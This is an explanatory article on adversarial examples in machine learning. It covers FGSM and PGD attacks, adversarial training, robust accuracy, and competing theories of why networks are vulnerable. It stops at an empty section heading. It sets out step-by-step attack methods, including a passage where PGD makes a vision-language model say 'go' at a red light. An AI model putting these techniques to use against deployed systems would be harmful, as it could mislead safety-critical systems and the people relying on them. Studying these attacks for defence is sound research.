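# Adversarial examples: why learned features can be exploited, and why the weakness persists

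## What adversarial examples are and how they are made

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong even though the correct answer has not changed. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of MIT lecture notes by Belyaeva, Chung and Finalyson (2018), gives a standard illustration. A neural network (a model made of layers of simple arithmetic units, whose adjustable numbers, or weights, come from training) correctly labels a photograph of a pig. An attacker then adds a faint pattern to the pixels, and the network labels the photograph an airliner, although a person comparing the two versions sees the same pig in both.

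Adversarial examples remain a security problem. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the official taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, mentions stop signs that vision systems misclassified as speed limit signs, and describes machine learning as still vulnerable to spectacular failures. But much of the scientific interest is in what networks have actually learned. A network that correctly labels thousands of new photographs appears to have learned what pigs look like. If it has, it is odd that a change nobody can see makes it label a pig as an airliner.

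### The definition

Take a classifier f, an input x and its true label y, and suppose that f labels x correctly. An adversarial example is an altered input x + δ that meets three conditions:

1. the size of the change δ is at most ε;
2. f(x + δ) is not y;
3. the true label of x + δ is still y.

The third condition is hard to check because nobody has a formula for the true label, so researchers pick an ε small enough that the condition obviously holds. With a large ε, it can fail. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may move every pixel by more than half of its range can turn any picture into a uniform grey square. Misclassifying that square doesn't reveal a weakness in the classifier, because the original label no longer applies.

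The limit ε is called the perturbation budget, and its meaning depends on how the size of a change is measured. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, one for each pixel in each of three colours. The most common measure, the L∞ norm, is the largest change to any single number. A budget of 8/255 in this norm lets every number move by up to 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, and the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. Attacks are most effective under an L∞ budget when they change every pixel a little, and under an L1 budget when they concentrate the change on the few numbers that most affect the model's output.

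These norms are all used to approximate "looks the same to a person", and none does so very well. Tilting a photograph by a few degrees leaves it recognisable but can change many pixel values by far more than 8/255. Belyaeva and colleagues therefore list small rotations and shifts among the alternative sets of permitted changes.

A budget is one part of a threat model, which states what the attacker may change, what they know and what they want. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack needs a particular one. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey by Biggio and Roli, calls these "error-generic" and "error-specific" attacks. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients, which are explained below. In a black-box attack, they have neither, and must either probe the model with queries or build an imitation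 and attack that. Attacking an imitation only helps if adversarial examples transfer, meaning that an example made for one model also works against another.

Most of the research assumes white-box access and control over the whole image, but few real attackers have either. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* notes that an attacker outside the laboratory can usually alter only part of a scene, for instance with a sticker, though they may not care whether anyone notices it. White-box attacks are better understood as a way to find out how badly a model can fail.

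### The discovery

Spammers were misspelling suspicious words and padding their messages with innocent ones for years before anyone spoke of adversarial examples. Early formal work on evasion covered only simple classifiers. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017, first published in 2013) gave a general method that followed the gradient of the classifier's score. Its main target was a detector of malicious PDF files that counted keywords. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them, since removal tends to corrupt the file. Against a linear detector, which adds up weighted counts, 5 to 10 additions were almost always enough to evade detection. An attacker with no access to the detector's weights did nearly as well by training an imitation on 100 files, labelled by querying the real detector.

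In the same year, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found the effect in image recognition and gave adversarial examples their name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They chose a wrong label and searched for the smallest change, in the L2 norm, that produced it while keeping every pixel within its legal range, rather than fixing a budget in advance. Solving this problem exactly is intractable, so they approximated the solution with a standard optimisation routine (L-BFGS) that traded the size of the change against the model's error. They made AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, label a series of randomly chosen photographs as ostriches.

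Two of their measurements have shaped the debate. On handwritten digits, perturbations with an average size of about 0.06 (pixel values run from 0 to 1) reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which made the digits hardly readable, still left accuracy at 51%. So the networks were fragile in particular directions rather than in general.

Szegedy and colleagues also measured whether adversarial examples transfer between networks. They split the training digits into two halves with no images in common and trained a network on each. Adversarial examples made for one network, with their perturbations enlarged to a size of 0.1, fooled the other 43% of the time, against 2.7% for random noise of equal size. At the original perturbation size of about 0.06, the rate was only 5.9%, against 2.4% for noise. Any explanation of adversarial examples therefore has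 to account for both the transfer and its limits.

### The fast gradient sign method

A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) replaced the slow search with a single step.

Training chooses weights θ that make a loss L(θ, x, y) small. The loss is high when the model gives little probability to the correct label y for input x. To reduce it, the training procedure computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, a list of how fast the loss rises as each weight increases, and moves the weights in the opposite direction. The attacker instead holds the weights fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the input, and changes the input to increase the loss.

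Write g for this gradient, with one entry for each of the n inputs. For a small change δ, the first-order approximation of the loss is

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

The first term on the right does not depend on δ, so the attacker only has to make the sum as large as possible while keeping every δᵢ between −ε and ε. Each term of the sum involves a different δᵢ, which means that the attacker can maximise the terms one at a time. The product gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and uses the whole budget. Hence

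δ = ε · sign(g),

and the approximation predicts that the loss will rise by ε times the sum of the absolute values of g. This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. Under an L2 budget the same argument gives a step along g itself, scaled to length ε. For a targeted attack, one computes the loss for the desired wrong label and steps downhill.

For logistic regression, a linear classifier that converts a weighted sum into a probability, the method finds the worst perturbation exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and perturbations with a budget of 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale raised its error from 1.6% to 99%. For deep networks, the first-order formula is an approximation, and sometimes a poor one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks are less linear along the FGSM direction than along random directions.

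### Projected gradient descent

If the approximation holds only close by, the natural remedy is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, does this. (Here it climbs the loss, so "ascent" would be the better word, but the name has stuck.) For an L∞ budget it runs as follows:

1. Start from x, or from a random point within ε of x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at the current point.
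3. Move every input by a small step α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient entry.
4. Pull back any input that has strayed more than ε from its original value, or outside the legal range for a pixel.
5. Return to step 2 until a set number of steps is complete. If time allows, restart from other random points and keep the most damaging result.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with a budget of 8 and steps of 2 on the 0-to-255 scale. They took 7 steps per image during training and 20 in their hardest test.

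The loss of a deep network has many local maxima as a function of its input, so PGD could in principle get stuck at one where the loss is much lower than at another nearby. To test this, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times for each of several images. The end points were far apart, but their losses were nearly identical. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD, though they conceded that isolated points with much higher loss might still exist.

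The same method works, with almost no change, on models that produce text. NVIDIA's engineers applied it to PaliGemma 2, a model that answers questions about images. They gave the model a picture of a red traffic light and asked whether to stop or go. They used the difference between the model's scores for "stop" and "go" as the loss. By the eighth of twenty steps, the model scored "go" higher than "stop".

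### Adversarial training and robust accuracy

Standard training minimises the average loss on unaltered data. Nothing in that objective concerns the points around each training image, so, as Belyaeva and colleagues remark, nobody should be very surprised when a model behaves badly there. Adversarial training puts the attacker into the objective. In the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it, the aim is to solve

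min over θ of E [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with every δ inside the budget,

where E stands for the average over the data. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training carried out on attacked inputs. In practice one draws a batch of images, runs PGD on each against the current weights, updates the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed images, and repeats with a new batch.

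This approach needs justification, because the worst perturbation changes whenever the weights do. Under certain smoothness conditions, Danskin's theorem from optimisation theory allows us to ignore that change, because the gradient of the inner maximum with respect to the weights equals the gradient of the loss at the worst perturbation. Deep networks violate those conditions, and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in Mądry and colleagues' experiments.

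The usual yardstick is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. The qualification matters more than it may seem. Here is how one and the same adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network performed for Mądry and colleagues, always with a budget of 8/255:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| FGSM, white-box | 56.1% |
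| PGD with 7 steps, white-box | 50.0% |
| PGD with 20 steps, white-box | 45.8% |
| PGD with 7 steps, transferred from an independently trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD with 7 steps, transferred from a copy with standard training | 86.0% |

Someone who tested this network only with examples from the standard copy would have concluded that it was almost invulnerable. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on accuracy under the worst perturbation in the budget, so a weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is.

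Biggio and colleagues had already encountered this problem in 2013. Their neural networks seemed much harder to evade than their other detectors because the gradient was close to zero for most malicious files, so the attack stalled almost at once. They added a term that pulled each file towards typical harmless ones, which allowed the attack to continue.

Even the true worst-case figure would apply to only one budget in one norm, so it would not show how the network performs at 16/255 or when someone rotates the image. It also counts errors the network makes without an attack. The network above got 54.2% of images wrong under the strongest attack, but about 12.7 points of that are mistakes it makes with no attacker present.

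### A worked example

How can changes that nobody can see add up to anything? A linear classifier is simple enough to check by hand. Suppose that it takes 3,072 inputs between 0 and 1, multiplies each by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, and adds up the results. A positive score means "pig" and a negative score means "airliner". The attacker may move each input by 8/255, or about 0.031. (Ignore the fact that some pixels already sit at the edge of their range.)

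Changing one input by the full budget of 8/255 shifts the score by a negligible 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.0003. But the attacker knows the weights, so they lower every input with a positive weight and raise every input with a negative one. All 3,072 changes then lower the score, by a total of 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96.

If a coin toss decides whether each input goes up or down, the individual shifts are as large as before, but they mostly cancel. Their total has an average of zero and a standard deviation of √3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017. The random perturbation is the same size as the attacker's in both the L∞ and L2 norms, but its typical effect is about 55 times smaller.

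Whether 0.96 is a large change depends on how much the score varies from picture to picture. If the inputs varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.25, the score would have a standard deviation of about 0.14, and the attack would move it by about seven standard deviations. Real pixels vary together, so the figure for a real classifier will differ, but the comparison with noise does not depend on how the pixels vary. The ratio of 55 is the square root of the number of inputs, 3,072, so it grows with image size and is about 388 for an image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours.

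The same arithmetic shows that transfer requires little agreement between classifiers. Suppose a second classifier has weights of the same size, and their signs match those of the first for 60% of the inputs. The perturbation made for the first classifier then pushes the second one's score the intended way on 60% of the inputs and the wrong way on 40%. The net shift is 0.2 × 0.96 ≈ 0.19, which is a fifth of the full effect but still eleven times the typical effect of noise.

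The arithmetic does not explain where the weights came from. In the logistic regression that Goodfellow and colleagues trained on 3s and 7s, the perturbation is the pattern of signs of the weights, and they observe that a person would not readily connect this pattern with the difference between a 3 and a 7. Yet the same weights classify unaltered digits with 98.4% accuracy. Goodfellow and colleagues lean towards seeing the strange pattern as a sign that the model has not learned what really distinguishes the digits, and compare such classifiers to "a Potemkin village that works well on naturally occuring data". Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, instead take the accuracy as evidence that such patterns carry real information about the label. The two interpretations differ on whether an attacker who flips a model's answer is exploiting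 a false pattern or a real one that people cannot see.

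## The view that models use real patterns people do not perceive

People recognise a dog by its ears and tail, but a classifier learns only from pixel values and labels, which don't indicate that ears are better evidence than a faint texture pattern no person would notice. Ilyas and colleagues argue that ordinary image collections are full of such patterns, that the patterns predict the labels of both training images and new ones, and that models rely on them because they improve accuracy. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, adversarial examples are a consequence of learning the data well, whereas most earlier work treated them as aberrations that better training might remove.

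### Many weak clues

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) had already illustrated the idea with a toy problem. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first input, x₁, equals y with probability p, say 95%, and −y otherwise. Each of the other d inputs is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

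With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of any one weak input matches the label only about 51% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 leaves the mean at 0.03y but cuts the standard deviation from 1 to 1/√10,000 = 0.01. That mean is three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, so the sign of the average matches the label about 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses the average easily beats one that uses x₁.

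Suppose an attacker can shift every input by up to 0.06. This hardly affects x₁, which is always +1 or −1, and it is small compared with the natural spread of the weak inputs. But shifting each weak input by 0.06 against the label changes its mean from 0.03y to −0.03y. The average of the weak inputs is then centered three standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, and accuracy falls to about 0.1%. The altered weak inputs have exactly the same distribution as unaltered weak inputs from the other class.

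A more sophisticated classifier would not help much. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if a classifier's error on unaltered data is at most e, its robust accuracy at a budget of 2η or more is at most e·p/(1 − p). With p = 0.95 this bound is 19e, so a classifier that is 99% accurate on unaltered data has a robust accuracy of at most 19%, and one that is 96% accurate has at most 76%.

The attack usually produces an x₁ that points to the true label and weak inputs that point to the other one. These inputs also disagree without an attack in the 5% of cases where x₁ is wrong, and there the weak inputs are right. A classifier cannot tell the two situations apart, so it must give the same answer in both. If it follows x₁, it is right on 95% of attacked inputs but wrong on 5% of unaltered ones. It therefore gains at most 19 points of robust accuracy (95/5) for each point of ordinary accuracy it loses.

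A classifier that uses x₁ alone is 95% accurate with or without the attack. Tsipras and colleagues show that adversarial training finds this solution for a standard type of linear classifier when η is at least 4/√d. Standard training instead produces a classifier that is more than 99% accurate on unaltered data and less than 1% accurate under attack. More data doesn't change this, because the weak inputs do predict the label.

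To test whether real images resemble the toy problem, Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. Standard training gave weight even to pixels that barely correlate with the label, and robust accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.2 was about 15%. Adversarial training gave no weight to pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold that depended on the budget, and robust accuracy was about 75%. Standard training on only the most strongly correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier.

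This fits the toy problem but leaves an important gap, as Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge. Some weak correlations in a finite set of digits are accidents, just as a thousand tosses of a fair coin rarely give exactly 500 heads. Standard training uses accidental correlations as readily as real ones. To find out which kind an attacker is exploiting, researchers have to check whether the patterns in the perturbations predict the labels of new images.

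### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. The labels are again +1 and −1, and E again stands for the average over the data.

- A feature is **ρ-useful**, for some ρ > 0, if E[ y·f(x) ] ≥ ρ. In other words, it correlates with the label.
- A useful feature is **γ-robustly useful**, for some γ > 0, if E[ min over δ of y·f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, where δ ranges over the permitted perturbations. It still correlates with the label after the attacker has done their worst to it.
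- A feature is **useful but non-robust** if it is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero, but is not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0.

In the toy problem with a budget of 0.06, x₁ has a usefulness of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, which the worst perturbation lowers to 0.84. The rescaled average of the weak inputs has a usefulness of about 0.95, which the worst perturbation lowers to about −0.95. The average is therefore the more useful feature, but it is non-robust.

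With a budget of 0.01, however, the same average would keep a correlation of about 0.63 and count as robust. The data alone do not separate robust features from non-robust ones, because the distinction depends on which perturbations researchers permit. They choose budgets to match what people overlook, which is why Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples a fundamentally human phenomenon.

Nor does standard training separate them. In this framework a classifier computes a weighted sum of features, b + Σ w_f·f(x), and answers with its sign. The simplest training loss is

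L = −E[ y·(b + Σ w_f·f(x)) ].

Expanding the loss gives one term for each feature, −w_f·E[ y·f(x) ], which is the feature's weight times its usefulness, with a minus sign. This term does not depend on the feature's robustness, so giving weight to any useful feature lowers the loss, whether or not an attacker could reverse its correlation with the label. The same is true of the more complicated losses used in practice. Weight on a non-robust feature can raise the loss only under adversarial training.

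Gabriel Goh of OpenAI pointed out a loophole in the definitions. The sum of a robust feature that carries information and a fragile one that carries none can qualify as a useful, non-robust feature. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definitions allow such mixtures, but argue that their experiments rule them out.

### The robust and non-robust training sets

Nobody can list the features of a photograph, let alone delete some of them. Ilyas and colleagues used trained networks as stand-ins. To build a training set in which only robust features are useful, they proceeded as follows:

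1. Train a network adversarially on CIFAR-10.
2. Take a training image x with label y, and record the activations in the network's second-to-last layer. These are the features from which the network computes its answer.
3. Pick another training image at random. Alter it by gradient descent, for 1,000 steps, until it produces nearly the same activations as x.
4. Store the altered image with the label y.

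Because the starting image is random, features that the network does not use should have no systematic connection with y, assuming the alteration leaves them unchanged. The features it uses should be about as informative as before.

As a control, they repeated the procedure with a network trained in the standard way. The images in this non-robust set mostly resemble their random starting pictures, so most of the labels look wrong to a person.

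They then trained new networks on each set with standard training and tested them on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test images. Budgets here are measured in the L2 norm, so a budget of 0.5 spread evenly over the image would change each color value by about 2.3 of the 255 brightness steps.

| Training data and method | No attack | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, standard training | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
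| Original images, adversarial training | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Robust set, standard training | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Non-robust set, standard training | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The third row is surprising because that network never trained on an adversarial example, yet it classified nearly half of the test images correctly at a budget of 0.25. Since weak attacks can make a network look robust, Ilyas and colleagues also attacked a network of this kind with up to 2,500 steps of PGD and with a different loss, and its accuracy barely changed. The pattern also held when the new network had a different architecture from the one that produced the images, so the images do not merely encode one network's weights.

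Changing only the images removed a good part of the vulnerability, so it is hard to attribute the vulnerability to the training procedure alone. But the robust set can't establish whether the patterns that disappeared from the images were informative. The non-robust set can't either, because a network from standard training presumably uses some robust features too, and these may account for part of the 87.7%.

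### Training on images that look mislabelled

The two remaining sets address the question directly. For each training image, Ilyas and colleagues chose a target class and ran PGD against a standard network until it classified the image as that class. They again limited the change to 0.5 in the L2 norm for CIFAR-10. They then stored the altered image with the target class as its label. A person would see dogs labelled as frogs, with no visible frog features.

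In the random set, t is a class picked at random. In the deterministic set, t is always the next class in the list. If "frog" comes after "dog", every dog image gets the label "frog".

They trained new networks on each set and tested them on unmodified, correctly labeled images. They repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which has larger photographs in nine broad classes such as dog, bird and insect.

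| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Deterministic targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score about 10% on CIFAR-10. Restricted ImageNet merges 203 ImageNet categories, 118 of which are kinds of dog, so always answering "dog" would score about 58% if the test images follow those proportions. But neither relabelled set would teach a network to always answer "dog", because all labels are equally common in the random set, and the most common label in the deterministic set is the class that follows "dog".

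*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) considers what would happen if adversarial examples were merely faults in a network. Suppose the original network gives a large weight to some pattern that has nothing to do with frogs in real photographs. An attacker can then produce the answer "frog" by adding a little of that pattern to an image. A new network trained on the altered images would learn that the pattern means "frog", which would leave it no better than guessing on real photographs. The new networks did much better than that, so the perturbations must have contained something that also distinguishes real frogs from other things.

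The same argument rules out the mixtures Goh described. If the attack reversed only a useless component, the informative robust component would still indicate the original class, and a network trained on the deterministic set would learn to associate that robust component with the wrong label.

A sceptic could argue that a network trained on the random set gets its accuracy on real images from an ordinary robust feature. Suppose that such a feature equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and that the attacker can move it by 0.1. Random labelling makes its correlation with the assigned label zero. The attack then moves it slightly towards the assigned label in every image, which produces a correlation of 0.1. This correlation is weak, but it has the right sign and nothing in the data counteracts it, so a network might learn from it.

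Robust features cannot explain the network's accuracy when the targets are deterministic. If every cat is labelled "dog" and every dog "cat", a robust feature has a correlation of −1 with the assigned label, and the attack can only bring it to −0.9. A network that relies on this feature will learn to call cats dogs and will do worse than chance on correctly labelled images. The 43.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 must therefore come from features that the attack reversed, which the network learned even though the robust features in its training images were associated with the wrong labels.

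Ilyas and colleagues also measured how much the networks learned from the misleading robust features. They relabelled the CIFAR-10 test images with the same shift, so that a dog counted as a "frog". The network trained on the deterministic set matched the shifted labels only 16.2% of the time, against 43.7% for the true ones. They then rebuilt the deterministic set by attacking an adversarially trained network, and a new network trained on it matched the shifted labels 65.5% of the time and the true ones 5.8%. A small perturbation cannot reverse the features that an adversarially trained network uses, so the new network had little to learn except to label dogs as "frogs".

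Training on the random set built from the adversarially trained network still gave 25.2% accuracy on the true labels, which suggests that a network can learn something from faint traces of robust features when no other evidence contradicts them. The 63.3% figure therefore probably overstates how much non-robust features contribute.

A last worry is that researchers have used the CIFAR-10 test images so often that success on them means less than it should. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set that other researchers assembled, the networks trained on the random and deterministic sets scored 55% and 44%, respectively, so the patterns evidently hold beyond the original dataset. Whether they count as real features is a separate question, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that they do not.

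### Why adversarial examples would transfer

Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial examples can transfer between separately trained networks, which is hard to explain if they are bugs. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on an internet forum, compares networks to hastily written programs that pass a set of tests. Such programs will have bugs, but it would be odd if they all had the same one.

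If adversarial examples reverse useful features, it is much easier to explain why they transfer between networks. The features are in the data, so networks that learn from similar data are likely to find many of the same ones. Tsipras and colleagues had noted this for their toy problem. Standard training on that problem always produces a classifier that relies on the weak inputs, so a perturbation that moves all of them against the label will fool every such classifier.

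If the explanation is right, adversarial examples made for one network should also transfer more often to types of network that are better at learning the non-robust features it uses. Ilyas and colleagues took the deterministic set they had made with a ResNet-50, a common design for image classifiers, and trained five architectures on it. They compared each architecture's accuracy on ordinary test images with how often adversarial examples for the ResNet-50 fooled a normally trained network of the same architecture. The architectures that learned more from the set were also more susceptible to transfer, even when the researchers counted only cases in which the normally trained network gave the attacker's chosen wrong answer.

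The correlation rests on only five architectures and has another possible explanation. Architectures that resemble the ResNet-50 may share both its useful features and its quirks, and the quirks could cause some of the transfer. But one set of adversarial examples that do not transfer also fits the correlation. Nakkiran (2019) constructed the set in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, and networks trained on it learned nothing useful about real images. When Engstrom and colleagues added it to their comparison, it fell on the same trend line.

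### Two ways of measuring distance

Ilyas and colleagues also analyse a mathematical model in which the source of the vulnerability is explicit. Inputs x belong to one of two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. Each class follows a normal distribution with mean yμ and covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the inputs vary in each direction. If the coordinates of x vary independently within each class, the most accurate classifier weights each coordinate by its entry in μ divided by its variance and outputs the sign of the total.

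Suppose a model has two inputs. The first has mean 2y and variance 1, and the second has mean 0.2y and variance 0.01 (standard deviation 0.1). The class means of both inputs lie two standard deviations from zero, so the inputs are equally informative. The best weights are 2/1 = 2 for the first and 0.2/0.01 = 20 for the second.

An attacker with an L2 budget measures a change v by its ordinary length, √(v₁² + v₂²). The Mahalanobis distance instead measures each component in standard deviations of the data, which gives √(v₁²/1 + v₂²/0.01). A step of 0.4 is 0.4 standard deviations along the first input but 4 along the second, enough to move the second input from the mean of one class to the mean of the other. The second input is therefore a non-robust feature, because a change to it can be small in L2 length but very large relative to the spread of the data.

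The first theorem of Ilyas and colleagues turns this mismatch into a formula. They consider an attacker who pays a penalty for longer perturbations, at a rate C, in place of a fixed budget. For a model fitted in the standard way, the attack then raises the loss by

Σᵢ [ (C·sᵢ/(C·sᵢ − 1))² − 1 ],

where sᵢ is the variance in direction i, and C must be large enough to keep every C·sᵢ above 1. With C = 200, variances of 1 and 0.01 give an increase of about 3.01, nearly all of it from the second input. If both variances were 0.505, which has the same total, the increase would be only 0.04. For a given total variance, the loss is smallest when the variance is equal in all directions, because the two measures of distance then agree up to a constant factor.

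The second theorem describes what adversarial training does in this setting. The model still learns the true means, but in place of each true variance s it learns

s/2 + 1/λ + √(s/λ + s²/4),

where λ falls as the budget grows. Without an attacker, 1/λ is zero and the formula returns s. With 1/λ = 0.2, the variance of 1 becomes 1.37, while the variance of 0.01 becomes 0.25, 25 times its true value. The larger the budget, the more 1/λ dominates and the more alike the learned variances become, which brings the model's measure of distance closer to the attacker's. The result is a blend of the two, and the model places less trust in the inputs that look precise.

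In the example, the weights change from 2 and 20 to about 1.46 and 0.8. The effect on accuracy, with an L2 budget of 0.4, is as follows:

| Classifier | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard weights (2 and 20) | 99.8% | 49.4% |
| Blended weights (1.46 and 0.8) | 98.2% | 95.1% |
| First input only | 97.7% | 94.5% |

The blended classifier gives up 1.6 points of ordinary accuracy and gains over 45 points under attack. It also does slightly better than a classifier that ignores the second input altogether, since even a fragile clue is worth a little weight. (These numbers are an illustration. Strictly, the theorem holds for small budgets and for an attacker who has to respect the limit only on average.)

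A third theorem concerns the direction in which a small change most affects the classifier's score. For the least favourable position of the class means, adversarial training brings this direction closer to the line joining those means. In the example, the angle between the direction and the line falls from about 79 degrees to about 23. The theorem may help to explain why a perturbation against a standard network looks like noise to a person. The attacker moves the image in the directions that most affect the score, and these need not make it look more like the other class.

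Robustness reduces accuracy somewhat in this example, as it does in the toy problem of Tsipras and colleagues, but Ilyas and colleagues stress that this trade-off is not inevitable. They construct another pair of distributions for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists. Standard training still finds an accurate classifier that an attacker can fool, because the classifier uses a predictive but non-robust feature that it does not need.

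### The limits of the claim

The title *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* is stronger than the paper's position. Engstrom and colleagues list two claims they did not mean to make.

Proponents of this view do not claim that every adversarial example reverses a useful feature. Overfitting to a limited sample can also produce adversarial examples, and they accept that Nakkiran's examples are bugs. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and notes that the theory does not cover them. An adversarial bug exploits a weakness specific to one set of weights, without adding or removing any feature of the data.

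Networks with the usual architecture and training procedure became considerably more robust when only the data changed, to the robust training set. An explanation that refers only to the architecture or the training procedure therefore cannot be complete. However, "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" does not claim that the data alone are responsible. A useful non-robust feature may exist in a set of images without every model learning it, and perhaps only certain architectures can learn the ones that attackers exploit.

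They do maintain that removing the bugs would not be enough, because a model with no defects would still be vulnerable as long as images contain useful non-robust features and training rewards their use. They see a similar limit on explaining a model's decisions in human terms, since a faithful explanation would have to mention features that people cannot perceive. None of these experiments measures how much of the vulnerability would remain if every bug were removed. The deterministic set shows that standard attacks reverse some useful features, but a single perturbation could do that and also exploit a quirk of the network.

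## The view that each model has its own defects

Many different networks would fit the same training images about equally well, and training produces only one of them. The errors an attacker finds may therefore be specific to that network, and if so, a better fit could remove them. Researchers have proposed several explanations for how the fit goes wrong.

### Rare pockets

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples occupy "pockets" of input space that random sampling almost never hits, even though nearly every image has one close by. They compared these pockets to the rational numbers, which lie everywhere on the number line although a number picked at random is almost certain to be irrational. In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) turned the analogy into a classifier for positive and negative numbers that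 is right on every irrational number and wrong on every rational one. Its error rate on randomly drawn numbers is zero, but every number has an adversarial example arbitrarily close to it.

This picture explains how a network can be accurate, resistant to random noise and easy to attack. It doesn't explain why training would produce such a strange rule. Szegedy and colleagues suspected that the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks was the cause, and calculated an upper bound on how much each layer of AlexNet could magnify a change in its input. The eight bounds range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is almost 800,000. A bound this large allows adversarial examples but doesn't prove that they exist, because there may be no perturbation that reaches the maximum at every layer. Szegedy and colleagues proposed penalising large bounds during training.

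They also tried a simpler remedy, weight decay, which penalises large weights. In linear classifiers of handwritten digits, making the penalty 10,000 times stronger raised the average perturbation needed to fool the classifier from 0.062 to 0.14, but it also raised test error from 7.4% to 20%.

Two findings count against the idea that adversarial examples lie in small, irregular pockets. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image of a digit steadily along the FGSM direction, the network's wrong answer persisted over a wide range of distances, so the adversarial region was broad. Adversarial examples also transfer between separately trained networks, even those trained on different images, though irregular pockets in such networks shouldn't coincide. Szegedy and colleagues themselves concluded that overfitting to one model could not be the whole explanation.

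### Too much linearity

Goodfellow and colleagues instead blamed the near-linearity of neural networks. Engineers build networks from parts whose output rises or falls in nearly straight lines, because such networks are easier to train. Since the response never levels off, thousands of tiny changes to the input can add up to a large change in the output, as they do in a linear classifier.

If this is right, a single straight step should be enough to fool a deep network, and it usually is. With a budget of 0.25, FGSM made one deep network misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Goodfellow and colleagues compared this network with a radial basis function (RBF) network, which is confident only about inputs close to a stored prototype. The RBF network misclassified 55.4% of adversarial digits, but with an average confidence of only 1.2%,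 against 60.6% on unaltered digits. However, RBF networks generalise poorly, and the deeper versions that were nonlinear enough to resist attack fitted even their training data badly. Goodfellow and colleagues hoped that better optimisation methods would eventually make strongly nonlinear models trainable.

Under the linear account, adversarial examples transfer between networks because the networks all resemble the linear classifier that would be learned from the same data. When a deep network and a linear classifier both misclassified an adversarial digit, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. For the deep network and the RBF network, the figure was 54.3%. Averaging over networks gave little protection. An ensemble of twelve misclassified 87.9% of examples made against only one of its members. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that ordinary attacks exploit the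 quirks of a single network.

Tanay and Griffin object that the linear argument compares the wrong quantities. A larger image gives the attacker more pixels to change, but it also gives the classifier more pixels of evidence, so the score being attacked grows too. They enlarged the digits from 28 to 200 pixels a side and trained linear classifiers to tell 3s from 7s. The error rate stayed at 2.7%, and the attacker needed almost the same change per pixel. (The attack gained on the score in the earlier worked example because its inputs varied independently. Neighbouring pixels in real images vary together.)

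Not every linear classifier has adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin generated images whose left half was random noise and whose right half was entirely black or entirely white. A linear classifier trained on them learned to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. An attacker has to turn the right half grey to reach the decision boundary, and at that point a person can't tell the class either. Linearity explains how small changes accumulate, but not why training produces weights that an attacker can exploit with a small change.

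### Tilted boundaries

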